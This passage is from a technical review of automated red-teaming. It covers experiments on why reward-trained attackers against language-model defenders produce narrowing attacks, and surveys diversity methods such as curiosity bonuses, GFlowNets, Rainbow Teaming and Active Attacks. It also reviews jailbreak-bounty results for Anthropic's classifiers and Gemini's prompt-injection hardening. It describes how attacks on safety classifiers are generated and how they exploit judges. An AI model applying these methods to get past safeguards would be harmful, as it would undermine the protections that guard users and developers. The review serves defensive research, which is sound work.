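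The half learning rate looks better in the table than it probably is, because that attacker also learned less. At checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.71 with the half learning rate and 0.87 with the normal one. This comparison uses one to four checkpoints per run, but it gives no sign that smaller steps keep more variety at the same success rate.

The runs also differ in how fast the attacker learns relative to the defender. The nominal ratio of their learning speeds, counting learning rates and steps per round, is about 100 to 1 at the normal setting, about 50 to 1 when the attacker's learning rate is halved, and infinite when the defender is frozen. At iteration 12, runs with higher ratios have narrower attacks.

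In min-max theory, the attacker should learn fast so that the defender trains against something close to the worst case. These runs suggest that a fast attacker also produces less varied attacks. This would be expected from the two-attack game, where an attacker that always plays its best response writes only one attack at a time. However, the nominal ratio is a crude measure of relative speed because of AdamW and the differing success rates, and three runs can't separate the effect of relative speed from that of the attacker's own learning rate.

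Each setting has only one run, and chance differences between runs are large early on. The runs with the learning and the frozen defender had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2. The three runs from the first study also had a learning defender. Their ADR at iteration 12 was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, compared with 0.891 for the new learning-defender run, so the new run was unusually varied at that point. The frozen-defender value of 0.496 is well below the average of 0.76 across these four runs, but with so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

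The late results are more dependable. Over the last few updates, the standard deviation across the first study's runs was only about 0.03. The difference between the learning and frozen defenders at iteration 24 is about that size, while the half-rate attacker is 0.15 above the normal one. Results after iteration 12 are exploratory, because Tava extended the runs after seeing the first results.

### Six possible causes

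Tava considered six explanations for the narrowing and compared what each would predict with the records of the runs.

**The defender adapts.** As the defender learns to block attacks, fewer kinds of attack might still work. Attacks also became alike in the frozen-defender run, so this isn't a necessary cause, but that run doesn't show what effect a strong defender would have. From round 8 on, the learning defender favoured the preferred reply more strongly than the untrained model did in all the recent training pairs that Tava checked. Yet 57% to 65% of training attacks still got past it in the last four iterations, about as many as got past the frozen defender (51% to 67%). With about 12 optimizer steps per update, the learning defender may have been too weak to force the attacker to change.

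**Some attacks work better.** Tava matched each attack to its nearest neighbour among the previous iteration's attacks on the same request. In iterations 2 to 12 of all three runs, attacks were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if their neighbour had succeeded. In iterations 13 to 24, the advantage was 10 to 14 points. It was about the same right after a defender update, so the updates were not removing it.

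The source of this advantage is unclear. The defender may have a real weakness, or the judge may be too quick to label certain replies harmful. In the second case, the attacker would have narrowed towards texts that trigger the judge's errors, and training on them would improve the defender little. Scoring the same attacks with a second judge, or trying them against another defender, would help distinguish these explanations.

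**The reward reinforces successful attacks.** In all 72 updates of the first study's runs, including the first updates, successful attacks were closer together than valid attacks overall, with an average distance 70% to 93% as large. An attacker that moves towards its successes therefore moves towards a narrower set. The 72 comparisons come from only three runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 72 separate experiments.

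It is less certain that strategies overrepresented among successes become more common in the next iteration, as they should if reward drives the narrowing. In the first study's runs, the correlations between a strategy's overrepresentation and its later growth were only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. A coarser analysis of the new runs gave 0.30 to 0.65. A direct test would measure how an update changes the probability of particular attacks, which Tava didn't do.

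One version of this explanation, that a few lucky attacks pull the attacker in one direction early on, seems insufficient. Lucky attacks could have this effect because GRPO gives a success an advantage of about 3.9 when it is the only one in a group of 16, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds. Groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage in the first three updates but only 2% to 8% in the last three, and attacks kept becoming more alike in between.

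**Tava rules out a skewed training sample as the reason attacks become alike.** Each update uses at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from the 1,170 to 1,490 with a nonzero advantage. A draw that happened to favour one kind of attack could lead the attacker to produce less varied attacks, but the selected attacks were 98% to 101% as varied as all valid attacks.

**A few very large updates can't be the main cause of the narrowing.** The average KL divergence from the base model was usually below 3, but it reached 2,562 at iteration 2 with the frozen defender and 979 at iteration 18 with the learning defender. The half-rate run had no such spikes and still narrowed to 0.705. The spikes may have made the frozen-defender run narrow sooner, because it had the largest early spikes and was the first to narrow.

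ADR is misleading because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Even before training, pairs of long attacks were about 0.20 apart and pairs of short ones about 0.25. Training lengthened the average attack from 221 characters to between 311 and 418, so ADR would have fallen somewhat even if the range of ideas had stayed the same.

Tava therefore also compared attacks of similar length. At iteration 24, this correction raises ADR from 0.552 to 0.68 with the learning defender, from 0.519 to 0.57 with the frozen one, and from 0.705 to 0.84 at half the learning rate. In the first study, the final values rise from about 0.62 to about 0.70. Length explains part of the decline, and about half in the half-rate run. The correction is unreliable because most of the late attacks fall in the longest group, which has no upper limit on length. When Tava generated a new set of attacks at iteration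 24, the corrected value for the learning defender was 0.54 instead of 0.68.

The best explanation is that some attacks have a persistent advantage, and a reward based only on success amplifies it. Tava didn't vary the reward, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Could the narrow attacker be at equilibrium?

An attacker that writes only a narrow range of attacks may have been trained correctly. If one attack works better than all others even against the best possible defense, the attacker at equilibrium writes only that attack. In the two-attack game, the attacker mixes both attacks evenly because the classifier can always counter whichever one is used more often.

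At equilibrium without a penalty, all the attacks that the attacker uses on a request must succeed equally often, since otherwise it would gain by using the more successful ones more. Tava's data allow a rough test of this, because one four-word opening came to dominate. With the learning defender, the most common opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks over iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% over the last four iterations. Over iterations 19 to 24, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and all others 52%.

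On this evidence, the attacker had not reached an equilibrium, although it had little left to gain from the attacks it was already using. If 85% of attacks use the common opening, the overall success rate is 60.5%, and using it every time would add only 1.5 points. Training still favored less varied attacks, however. With these numbers, GRPO gives attacks with the common opening an average advantage of about +0.03 and the others about −0.17. Over iterations 17 to 21, Tava recorded averages near zero for attacks with the opening and between −0.12 and −0.18 for the others.

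The KL penalty weakens the test. With a penalty, the quantity that must be equal for all attacks is

$$\text{success rate}-\beta\log\frac{p(\text{attack})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{attack})}$$

An attack that training has made much more likely than it was under the reference model must therefore succeed more often to offset the penalty. At Tava's $\beta$ of 0.005, a ten-point gap in success between two attacks balances a difference of 20 in the logarithm, which means training has multiplied the more successful attack's probability by a factor about 500 million times as large as the other's.

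That factor is possible because it applies to the probability of a whole text. An attack of 311 characters has about 70 tokens, and making each token a third more likely multiplies the probability of the text by that factor. GRPO's rescaling of the rewards roughly doubles the required difference in log-probability, so each token would have to become about 80% more likely. A penalty that looks negligible could therefore account for the whole gap. Checking this would require separate KL divergences for attacks with and without the opening, but Tava reports a single figure for all attacks together.

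Differences between requests could also produce the gap. The attacker may have mostly used the other openings on requests that the defender was better at refusing. Those openings would then have a lower average success rate even if every opening worked equally well on any given request.

The defender's results are stronger evidence about whether the two models reached an equilibrium, where the defender couldn't do better against the current attacker. Each defender update lasted only a dozen steps. Most attacks shared an opening and still succeeded about 60% of the time, so more training against them would very likely have helped the defender. Attacks narrowed just as much when the defender was frozen and couldn't respond, so the narrowing in these runs probably comes from how the attacker learns, not from an equilibrium.

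The test also covers only attacks that the attacker still writes. An abandoned attack might succeed 90% of the time against the current defender, but the measured success rates would not include it.

### Why self-play seemed to keep attacks varied

Liu and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with Self-RedTeam, where one model plays both attacker and defender. Its attacks used a wider range of tactics than those of an attacker trained alone and were 17.8% more diverse, measured by the similarity of their embeddings.

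The two sets of results may not conflict. At iteration 12, Tava's attacker was also far more varied with a learning defender than with a frozen one, and the difference disappeared only with further training. Self-RedTeam's runs stop after 200 steps, and self-play might likewise only delay the loss of diversity. Optimizer steps aren't comparable between the two methods, so the end of a Self-RedTeam run can't be matched to a particular Tava iteration.

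Self-play might also do more than delay the loss of diversity. Besides updating its defender more often, Self-RedTeam gives its attacker two ways to win, while Tava's attacker has one. Self-RedTeam's attacker can provoke either a harmful reply or a refusal of a harmless request, and those goals call for different texts. A longer Self-RedTeam run, with diversity measured throughout and a frozen-defender run for comparison, would show whether the benefit lasts.

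Bullwinkel and colleagues, who reported the collapse in diversity that Tava set out to reproduce, also alternate updates between the two models. Nobody seems to have compared self-play with alternating updates while keeping the reward and the learning algorithm the same.

### What different diversity measures miss

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. The table compares four measures that Tava used. The strategy figures come from one run in the first study, and the other figures come from the second study's run with a learning defender.

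| Measure | Change during training | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | Fell from 0.211 to 0.109 | Part of the fall comes from longer texts |
| Mix of strategy labels | Became more even | Near-copies with the same label |
| Shared three-word sequences | Almost none | Attacks that repeat an idea in new words |
| Most common four-word opening | Rose from 7–16% of attacks to 83–88% | Anything after the fourth word |

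Tava summarised the strategy mix by adding the squares of the strategies' shares. The sum fell from 0.400 to 0.277, equivalent to a change from 2.5 equally common strategies to 3.6. By that measure, the attacker's mix of strategies had become more varied, even though attacks within each strategy had become more alike.

Two runs can also have the same ADR even though their attackers worked very differently. In the first study, runs 1 and 3 both had an ADR of 0.63 at the final check, but run 1 ended with 79% of its successes in hypothetical framing, while the most common strategy in run 3 made up only 32%. A developer comparing the runs by ADR alone would miss this difference.

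The wording measure failed because it had almost no room to change. It takes all the three-word sequences that appear in either of two attacks and finds the share that appear in only one. In the cabinet example, two of the attacks are "Write a story in which Ana explains how to open the red cabinet" and "Write a play in which Ben explains how to open the red cabinet". Each has 11 sequences and they share five, so the distance is 12/17, or about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they are essentially the same attack. Tava's untrained attacker already scored around 0.95, and the value stayed within a few percent of that throughout.

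GX-Chen and colleagues found a sharper divergence between diversity measures when they trained a chat model with GRPO on creative questions. Diversity of wording, measured from word sequences, rose from 0.413 to 0.497, while diversity of meaning, measured from embeddings, fell from 0.220 to 0.193.

ADR also doesn't measure similarity between attacks on different requests, because it compares only attacks on the same request. Tava measured this similarity separately and found that it increased too. With the learning defender, the average distance between attacks on different requests fell from 0.232 to 0.136, so the attacker was using much the same template for every request. This could matter more for a safety classifier than for a chat model, because a classifier trained on such attacks could reduce its loss by learning to flag the template while learning little about the harmful requests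 inside it.

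## Trials of ways to keep attacks varied

If attacks become similar because the attacker is rewarded only for success, a developer could change the reward, the search for attacks, the training objective or the opponent. Researchers have tried all four, nearly always with a chat model as the target.

Variety alone is easy to get, since an untrained attacker's output is already varied. A useful method has to raise variety without making the attacks fail more often. The attacks should also be truly harmful, not just according to the judge, and a defender trained on them should resist kinds of attack it hasn't seen. Several of the trials tested only variety and attack success.

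### Bonuses for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, paid the attacker for writing something new. One bonus penalises word sequences that appeared in earlier attacks. Another penalises similar meaning:

$$B(x)=-\sum_{x'\in\text{history}}\text{sim}(x,x')$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two attacks. When the task was to continue a film review, the attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained without bonuses, and its attacks were more varied in both wording and meaning. A stronger KL penalty also raised variety, but at the cost of success. A higher sampling temperature raised it less than the bonuses did.

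The formula can rate a new attack as less novel than another copy of an old one. If all embeddings have length 1, the sum depends on the past embeddings only through their average. Suppose half the history is copies of one story, half is copies of one spelling trick, and the story and the trick have a similarity of 0. Another copy of the story has an average similarity of 0.5 to the history, while a new attack with a similarity of 0.7 to both the story and the trick has an average of 0.7. This may be one reason why, as *DiveR-CT* (2024) found, such history-based rewards encourage variety at first but work less well as training continues.

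The attacks may also not have been very harmful. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from Llama 2, a chat model trained to avoid such replies. One prompt asked for the most important thing a child can do for a parent. The model oddly replied that a child can't do anything for a parent, and the classifier rated this 85% likely to be toxic. A novelty bonus could make such errors more common, because it rewards the attacker for unusual text, on which the classifier may be unreliable.

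In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first had a language model write a long list of different goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts in a row at each goal, and each attempt earned a novelty bonus of 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier attempt. In the example above, the copy would earn a bonus of 0 and the new attack 0.3. The bonus multiplied the reward for success, so a novel attack that failed earned almost nothing.

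They also remove the part of the embedding that represents the goal. Suppose an embedding has four numbers, two for the goal (red or blue cabinet) and two for the style (story or misspelling). A story about the red cabinet is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0). If the attacker next writes a story about the blue cabinet, (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0), the plain bonus is 0.64. If it keeps the red cabinet but switches to misspelling, (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), the bonus is only 0.36, so the attacker gets a larger bonus for abandoning its goal than for changing its style. With the first two numbers removed, the bonus is 0 for changing the goal and 1 for changing the style.

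The table gives results against GPT-4 Turbo. Variety is the average distance between embeddings. The third column measures success with a general moderation model, and the fourth uses the goal's own test.

| Attacker's reward | Variety | Success | Success at the specific goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.02 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity bonuses | 0.08 | 69% | 1% |
| Goal tests, one attempt | 0.11 | 89% | 15% |
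| Goal tests, several attempts, plain bonus | 0.15 | 86% | 3% |
| Goal tests, several attempts, style bonus | 0.14 | 79% | 3% |

The attacks became much more varied and moderately less successful, but they rarely produced the output specified in the goal. Beutel and colleagues explain that the attacker mostly learned to trigger the moderation model and ignored the goal's own test. Their results on prompt injection, where only the goal's test counted, are more convincing. Those attacks succeeded 32% to 42% of the time and were nearly as varied as those of an untrained attacker, which succeeded 2% of the time.

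Later tests of the curiosity bonus were less favourable. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attacker trained with the bonus produced no successful attacks on two safety-trained chat models. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) reports fairly high variety in the embeddings of such an attacker's prompts, but all the examples it gives are questions about weaknesses in computer networks.

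### Why varied wording isn't enough

A simpler idea is to reward the attacker for being unpredictable. Bullwinkel and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switches on when the attacker's token choices become too predictable, and grows when its attacks are failing. The bonus applies only to the first five tokens, where the attacker usually commits to a strategy. They also tried on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which estimates whether each token's update would raise or lower entropy and rescales the updates so the two effects cancel. All three attackers in the table trained for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1.

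| | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance between embeddings | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made attacks slightly more varied but lowered attack success by about ten points. It was also hard to tune. The run in the table used a maximum strength of 0.1, and at 0.15 the attacker's text became incoherent. OPEFO kept entropy steady without lowering success, but the attacker still used its usual thriller and crime-novel framing. With the entropy bonus, the attacker also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard these as variations on one approach, putting the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting.

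If each text uses one strategy, the entropy of the whole text splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{text})=H(\text{strategy})+H(\text{wording}\mid\text{strategy})$$

Suppose an attacker always uses the prompt "Write a story in which Ana explains how to open the red cabinet", but fills in the name from a list of 32 equally likely names. The entropy of its attacks is 5 bits, all from the wording. Another attacker uses four strategies equally often, with one fixed text for each. Its entropy is 2 bits, although its attacks differ far more. The easiest way to earn an entropy bonus is therefore to vary the wording, since changing the strategy might reduce the attacker's success and changing the name doesn't.

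Hong and colleagues also found that an entropy bonus alone slightly increased the distance between embeddings but didn't reduce repeated word sequences. Most of the improvement therefore came from the novelty bonuses.

### One slot for each kind of attack

A developer can also list the strategies in advance and require attacks of each kind. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, fill an archive with ten risk categories along one side and ten attack styles along the other, which gives 100 slots. No model's weights change. Each iteration has four steps:

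1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and pick a slot to improve, favouring slots whose current prompt is weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the slot's risk category and then its attack style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original's.
4. Send it to the target and have a judge compare the reply with the one that the slot's current prompt drew. The prompt with the more harmful reply keeps the slot.

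After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the archive's prompts succeeded against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. Samvelyan and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments of harm with those of human raters on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the raters 81% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (83%).

The archive guarantees variety only along the two dimensions the developer chose. The method also relies on the rewriting model to produce the requested category and style, so a prompt in the "misspellings" slot might not contain any. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores several prompts per slot instead of one, which gives a defender more examples of each kind of attack but doesn't add new kinds.

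Lal and colleagues tested whether an attacker can find kinds of harm that nobody has listed. Theirs is the only trial here that attacks a safety classifier, in this case a public tool for scoring toxic comments. They hid one of five types of toxicity, such as threats, and started from 25 comments of the other types. A rewritten comment counted only if it fooled the classifier and belonged to the hidden type. Their method, Discover-Adapt, has a language model name a type of toxicity, either one it sees in the comment or one it knows about, and then rewrite the comment to fit that type.

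A tool that makes small edits with GPT-2 fooled the classifier most often, in 35% to 48% of cases depending on the hidden type, but its attacks tended to stay within known types. The best prompting method produced a useful example of a new type in 5% of attempts, so a training loop would need about 20 attempts for each one. Lal and colleagues didn't retrain the classifier on the attacks they found.

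### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, does not need a list of strategies. It learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning favours the output with the highest reward. The table shows how often an ideal attacker would write each of three attacks with rewards of 5, 4 and 1.

| Objective | Reward 5 | Reward 4 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
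|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Sample in proportion | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4.2 |
| Sample in proportion to the tenth power | 90% | 10% | almost 0% | 4.9 |
| Keep rewards above 3, then imitate them equally | 50% | 50% | 0% | 4.5 |

Lee and colleagues applied this to attacks on chat models. With $R(x)$ for an attack's reward and $Z$ for the total reward of all possible attacks, their training minimises

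$$\left(\log Z+\log p(x)-\log R(x)\right)^2$$

With $Z=10$ in the example, the loss is zero for all three attacks when their shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. If the attacker generated the second attack only 1% of the time, that attack's loss would be about 13.6, so training would push its share up strongly. This works only if the attack appears in training, so the method stores past attacks in a replay buffer and trains on them again.

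Sampling attacks in proportion to their score doesn't guarantee variety by itself. Lee and colleagues raised the harm score to the power $1/\beta$ and tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1. At $\beta=0.1$ (third row of the table), the best attack again makes up most of the samples. In Yun and colleagues' version, the target distribution is the same as the ideal update for an attacker with a KL penalty, and GX-Chen and colleagues showed that this distribution is narrow when $\beta$ is small. Any advantage over the KL penalty then has to come from how the attacker learns, for example from its stored attacks.

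The other problem is that the shares apply to individual texts, not strategies. If a story attack has 100 wordings with a reward of 4 each, and a spelling trick has one wording with a reward of 5, the stories get 400 of the 405 units of reward, so an ideal GFlowNet would write a story about 99% of the time.

Lee and colleagues had trouble balancing success and variety by adjusting $\beta$, so they added a second stage. It collects every attack that scored above a threshold and trains a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them all equally, as in the last row of the table. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model, the second stage raised the success rate from 12% to 85%. An attacker trained only for reward reached 98%, but its prompts were almost identical. Those prompts failed completely on nine of ten other chat models, whereas the two-stage attacker's prompts succeeded on 23% to 77% of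 attempts, depending on the model.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, found that estimating $Z$ makes training unstable. Their version compares two attacks at a time, so $Z$ cancels out:

$$\left(\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

The method ignores pairs of texts with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise in the judge's scores. It also gives no reward to a text whose least likely words are too improbable. Without this limit, both this method and the original GFlowNet produced only gibberish and no successful attacks. The judge gave gibberish harm scores of about 0.2 to 0.3, and there are very many possible gibberish texts. For example, a million of them with a reward of 0.25 have 250 times the total reward of 1,000 real attacks with a reward of 1, so even a perfectly trained GFlowNet would write mostly gibberish.

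Kwon and colleagues compared several methods by using each to generate 1,024 attacks against a small Qwen chat model. They grouped the successful attacks by similarity and counted the groups. The methods included PPO, an ordinary policy-gradient method, and Jailbreak-R1, an existing attacker that they didn't retrain for this target.

| Attacker | Groups of distinct attacks | Attack success rate |
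|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 92% |
| PPO with curiosity bonus | 4 | 37% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 94% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 93% |

The comparison of PPO, GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet is the clearest evidence in these trials that attacks can become more varied while succeeding equally often. The other rows are harder to interpret because the number of groups depends on the number of successful attacks. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes, and nearly every one formed its own group. Stable-GFlowNet had about 950 successes, or seven per group.

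GFlowNets don't always produce varied attacks. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) reports high success rates from 12 experiments in Turkish and English, but lists the similarity of the attacks as a weakness.

### Retraining the target and resetting the attacker

Yun and colleagues noticed that GFlowNet attackers still settled on whatever was easiest to find. In their examples, one attacker asked again and again how to find someone's home address. Their method, Active Attacks, removes the easy attacks one group at a time:

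1. Train a GFlowNet attacker against the chat model and store its successful attacks.
2. Fine-tune the chat model to refuse all the attacks stored so far.
3. Reset the attacker to its original weights and empty its replay buffer.
4. Repeat for five rounds, then train a final attacker to imitate the attacks from every round.

With this method, the attacks covered six of the 11 hazard categories in the guard model Llama Guard 2, while the examples from each earlier method fell into a single category. The new attacks had an average success rate of 89% against four untrained chat models, compared with 97% for the ordinary GFlowNet. The extra fine-tuning added 6% to the training time.

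Two differences may explain why this worked when Tava found that a learning defender only delayed narrowing. Tava's attacker kept its weights between rounds, so it could carry the same template forward, and each defender update was small. Yun and colleagues reset the attacker and retrained the target together, so their main comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Their final attacker also learns from five rounds of attacks at once, so it can be varied even if each round's attacker was narrow. Pools of past attackers, such as *FORK*'s opponent mixture and ARLAS's population, similarly expose the defender to several attackers, each of which may be narrow.

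Some of the added variety comes from harmless prompts. For example, one published attack is a question about the best treatment for tetanus. The guard model placed it under "specialized advice", but the chat model's answer was ordinary medical information.

### Do varied attacks train better defenders?

The table compares the trials on the attacks' variety, harm and value for training. "Not tested" in the last column means that the method's developers didn't use it to train a defender.

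| Trial | More variety at equal success? | Were the attacks harmful? | Did a defender resist other attacks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Yes, on continuing reviews | Some clearly weren't | Not tested |
| Beutel and colleagues | Success fell somewhat | They rarely met the specific goal, except in prompt injection | Not tested |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, entropy bonus | No, success fell by ten points | Not checked separately | Not tested |
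| Samvelyan and colleagues | More variety than PPO but less success, in Kwon and colleagues' test | Mostly, judging by agreement with people | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Success fell from 98% to 85% | Not checked separately | Yes |
| Kwon and colleagues | Yes | Results held with other judges | Yes |
| Yun and colleagues | Success fell from 97% to 89% | Some clearly weren't | Yes |

In the most detailed test of defenders, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four chat models to refuse 1,024 attacks from one method, then attacked the copies with every method. The next table gives the average attack success rate. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method with no reward for variety.

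| Defender trained on attacks from | REINFORCE attacks | Curiosity attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| REINFORCE | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| Curiosity bonus | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Almost every defender blocked the kind of attack it trained on, so the more useful tests use attacks from a different method. Defenders trained on attacks from the curiosity bonus blocked GFlowNet attacks no better than defenders trained on REINFORCE attacks did, and they blocked attacks from Active Attacks only slightly better. This suggests that the extra variety in wording didn't help much. Training on GFlowNet attacks helped more, and training on attacks from Active Attacks helped most.

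The paper's best-known figure, a more than 400-fold improvement, comes from one of the four models. On that model, Active Attacks succeeded against the GFlowNet-trained defender 31.28% of the time, while the GFlowNet's attacks succeeded against the defender trained on Active Attacks 0.07% of the time. The figure is the ratio of these two rates, not an improvement on a single test, and such a ratio can be very large when one rate is close to zero.

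The attacks also helped protect other models. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, on attacks found on a model with 1.5 billion. Llama then resisted 99% of the combined attacks from all methods. When fine-tuned on GFlowNet attacks instead, it resisted 71%, about the same as when fine-tuned on attacks from an untrained model that had seen a few examples (72%).

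Kwon and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they trained a chat model on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, no attack method succeeded against it more than 0.8% of the time. When they trained it on Rainbow Teaming's attacks instead, the ordinary GFlowNet still succeeded 64% of the time. Rainbow Teaming's archive covers many attack styles by design, but evidently not the ones the GFlowNet found.

Part of these gains could come from the chat model refusing too much, since both groups train it to refuse every attack. The risk is probably greater with varied attacks, because learning to refuse many kinds of request makes a model more likely to refuse any request. Yun and colleagues tested general abilities such as mathematics and factual knowledge and found no decline, but those tests don't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

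The "unseen" attacks in these two studies also come mostly from similar attackers, often built on the same small model and trained with rewards from the same guard model, so they are a weaker test than the persona prompts in DAN. Samvelyan and colleagues report that training on their archive improves resistance both to unseen attacks and to new rounds of their own method.

None of these trials retrained a safety classifier on varied attacks. The approach should also work for classifiers, but the attacks would need more careful checking. If the tetanus question were labeled unsafe in the training data, the classifier would learn to flag ordinary medical questions.

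## What developers report from deployed classifiers

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents retrain their defences as people find new attacks, so their reports might show whether repeated hardening converges in practice. However, none of these reports covers a safety classifier trained against an attacker that learns from reward. Anthropic has published detailed results on safety classifiers, but its automated attacker is prompted rather than trained by reward. OpenAI trains attackers by reward, but uses them to harden AI agents. Google hardens its Gemini model with attacks from search and prompting.

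### Anthropic's classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, which they call a constitution. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category. The developers then translate and paraphrase these texts and apply known jailbreak techniques to them. They also prompt a model to write new attacks from descriptions of such techniques. They don't train this model with a reward, so its attacks can't become less varied during training, as those of Tava's attacker did. But it also doesn't learn what the classifier misses, and the descriptions in its prompt limit how far its attacks can vary.

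Training on more kinds of transformation generally made the classifiers catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate. This is evidence that varied attacks help a classifier, whereas the trials of diversity methods tested their benefit only for chat models. But people wrote the list of transformations, and a trained attacker might not produce the same kind of variety.

Anthropic then paid people to attack a prototype, and about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined in this test as one method that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The highest-scoring attempts mostly exploited the automated grading rather than weaknesses in the classifiers, so the judge was vulnerable to human attackers too.

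The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version refused about 1.7% and let through fewer of the prompts that people had written against the prototype than the prototype did. This comparison favours the improved version, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, because those people had never attacked it. They give no success rates for new attacks after each retraining. For a version that covers only chemical weapons, they report that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

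Later testing found two more classes of attack, which exploited the use of separate classifiers to check the prompt and the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares that design with three successors, each tested by people who were offered money to break it. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

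| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
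| The same, with a probe of the chat model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The rate falls at every step, but the counts are small. If the last system were as easy to break as the third, 198,000 queries would turn up no more than one vulnerability about half the time. The evidence is stronger that the first system was weaker than the others. If all four were equally hard to break, the first would account for 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4% of the time. But that figure overstates the evidence, because it relies on each query being an independent chance of success, while real attackers build on their earlier attempts.

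Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants practice questions with the grading criteria, and paying more for universal attacks. These changes should have made attackers more effective, so the true improvement may be larger than it appears in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues achieved the largest drop, between the first two systems, by giving their existing type of prompt classifier the reply as an additional input, not by training on new attacks. The min-max theorems describe where a classifier's parameters end up when its inputs are fixed, so they don't cover this kind of progress.

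Paid participants found four universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on all eight questions, for the first system, one for the second and none for the third or fourth. But experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the third, with considerable effort and automated tools, so a universal jailbreak may exist even if paid participants don't find one. Nobody had yet found one for the fourth system when Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* introduced it.

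These comparisons make only limited use of old attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested individual components on about 7,000 saved exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data. They didn't publish a cross-play table of all four systems against the attacks from each campaign, so a weakness that returned could go unnoticed. They also warn that developers who rely on synthetic tests alone may overfit to them. They leave using automated red-teaming to produce better training data for future work.

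### One round of hardening at Google

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a single step of adversarial training, from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5. The attacks are meant to make the model send a user's private data to an attacker. Three search methods find text that does this, and a prompted model expands the successes into thousands of variants for training. None of these methods updates an attacker's weights.

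Gemini's developers first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then reran the attack searches directly against Gemini 2.5.

| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (rewrites readable prompts) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
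| Actor-critic (one model suggests, another criticises) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (adds random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Fresh attacks became less successful in all six comparisons, by an average of 47 percentage points. Protection was nearly complete against random tokens but almost absent against TAP in the calendar setting, which the adversarial training had left out. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had used only the replay. The replay and the new searches covered different tools, so the difference between 18% and 94.6% doesn't measure the effect of adaptation.

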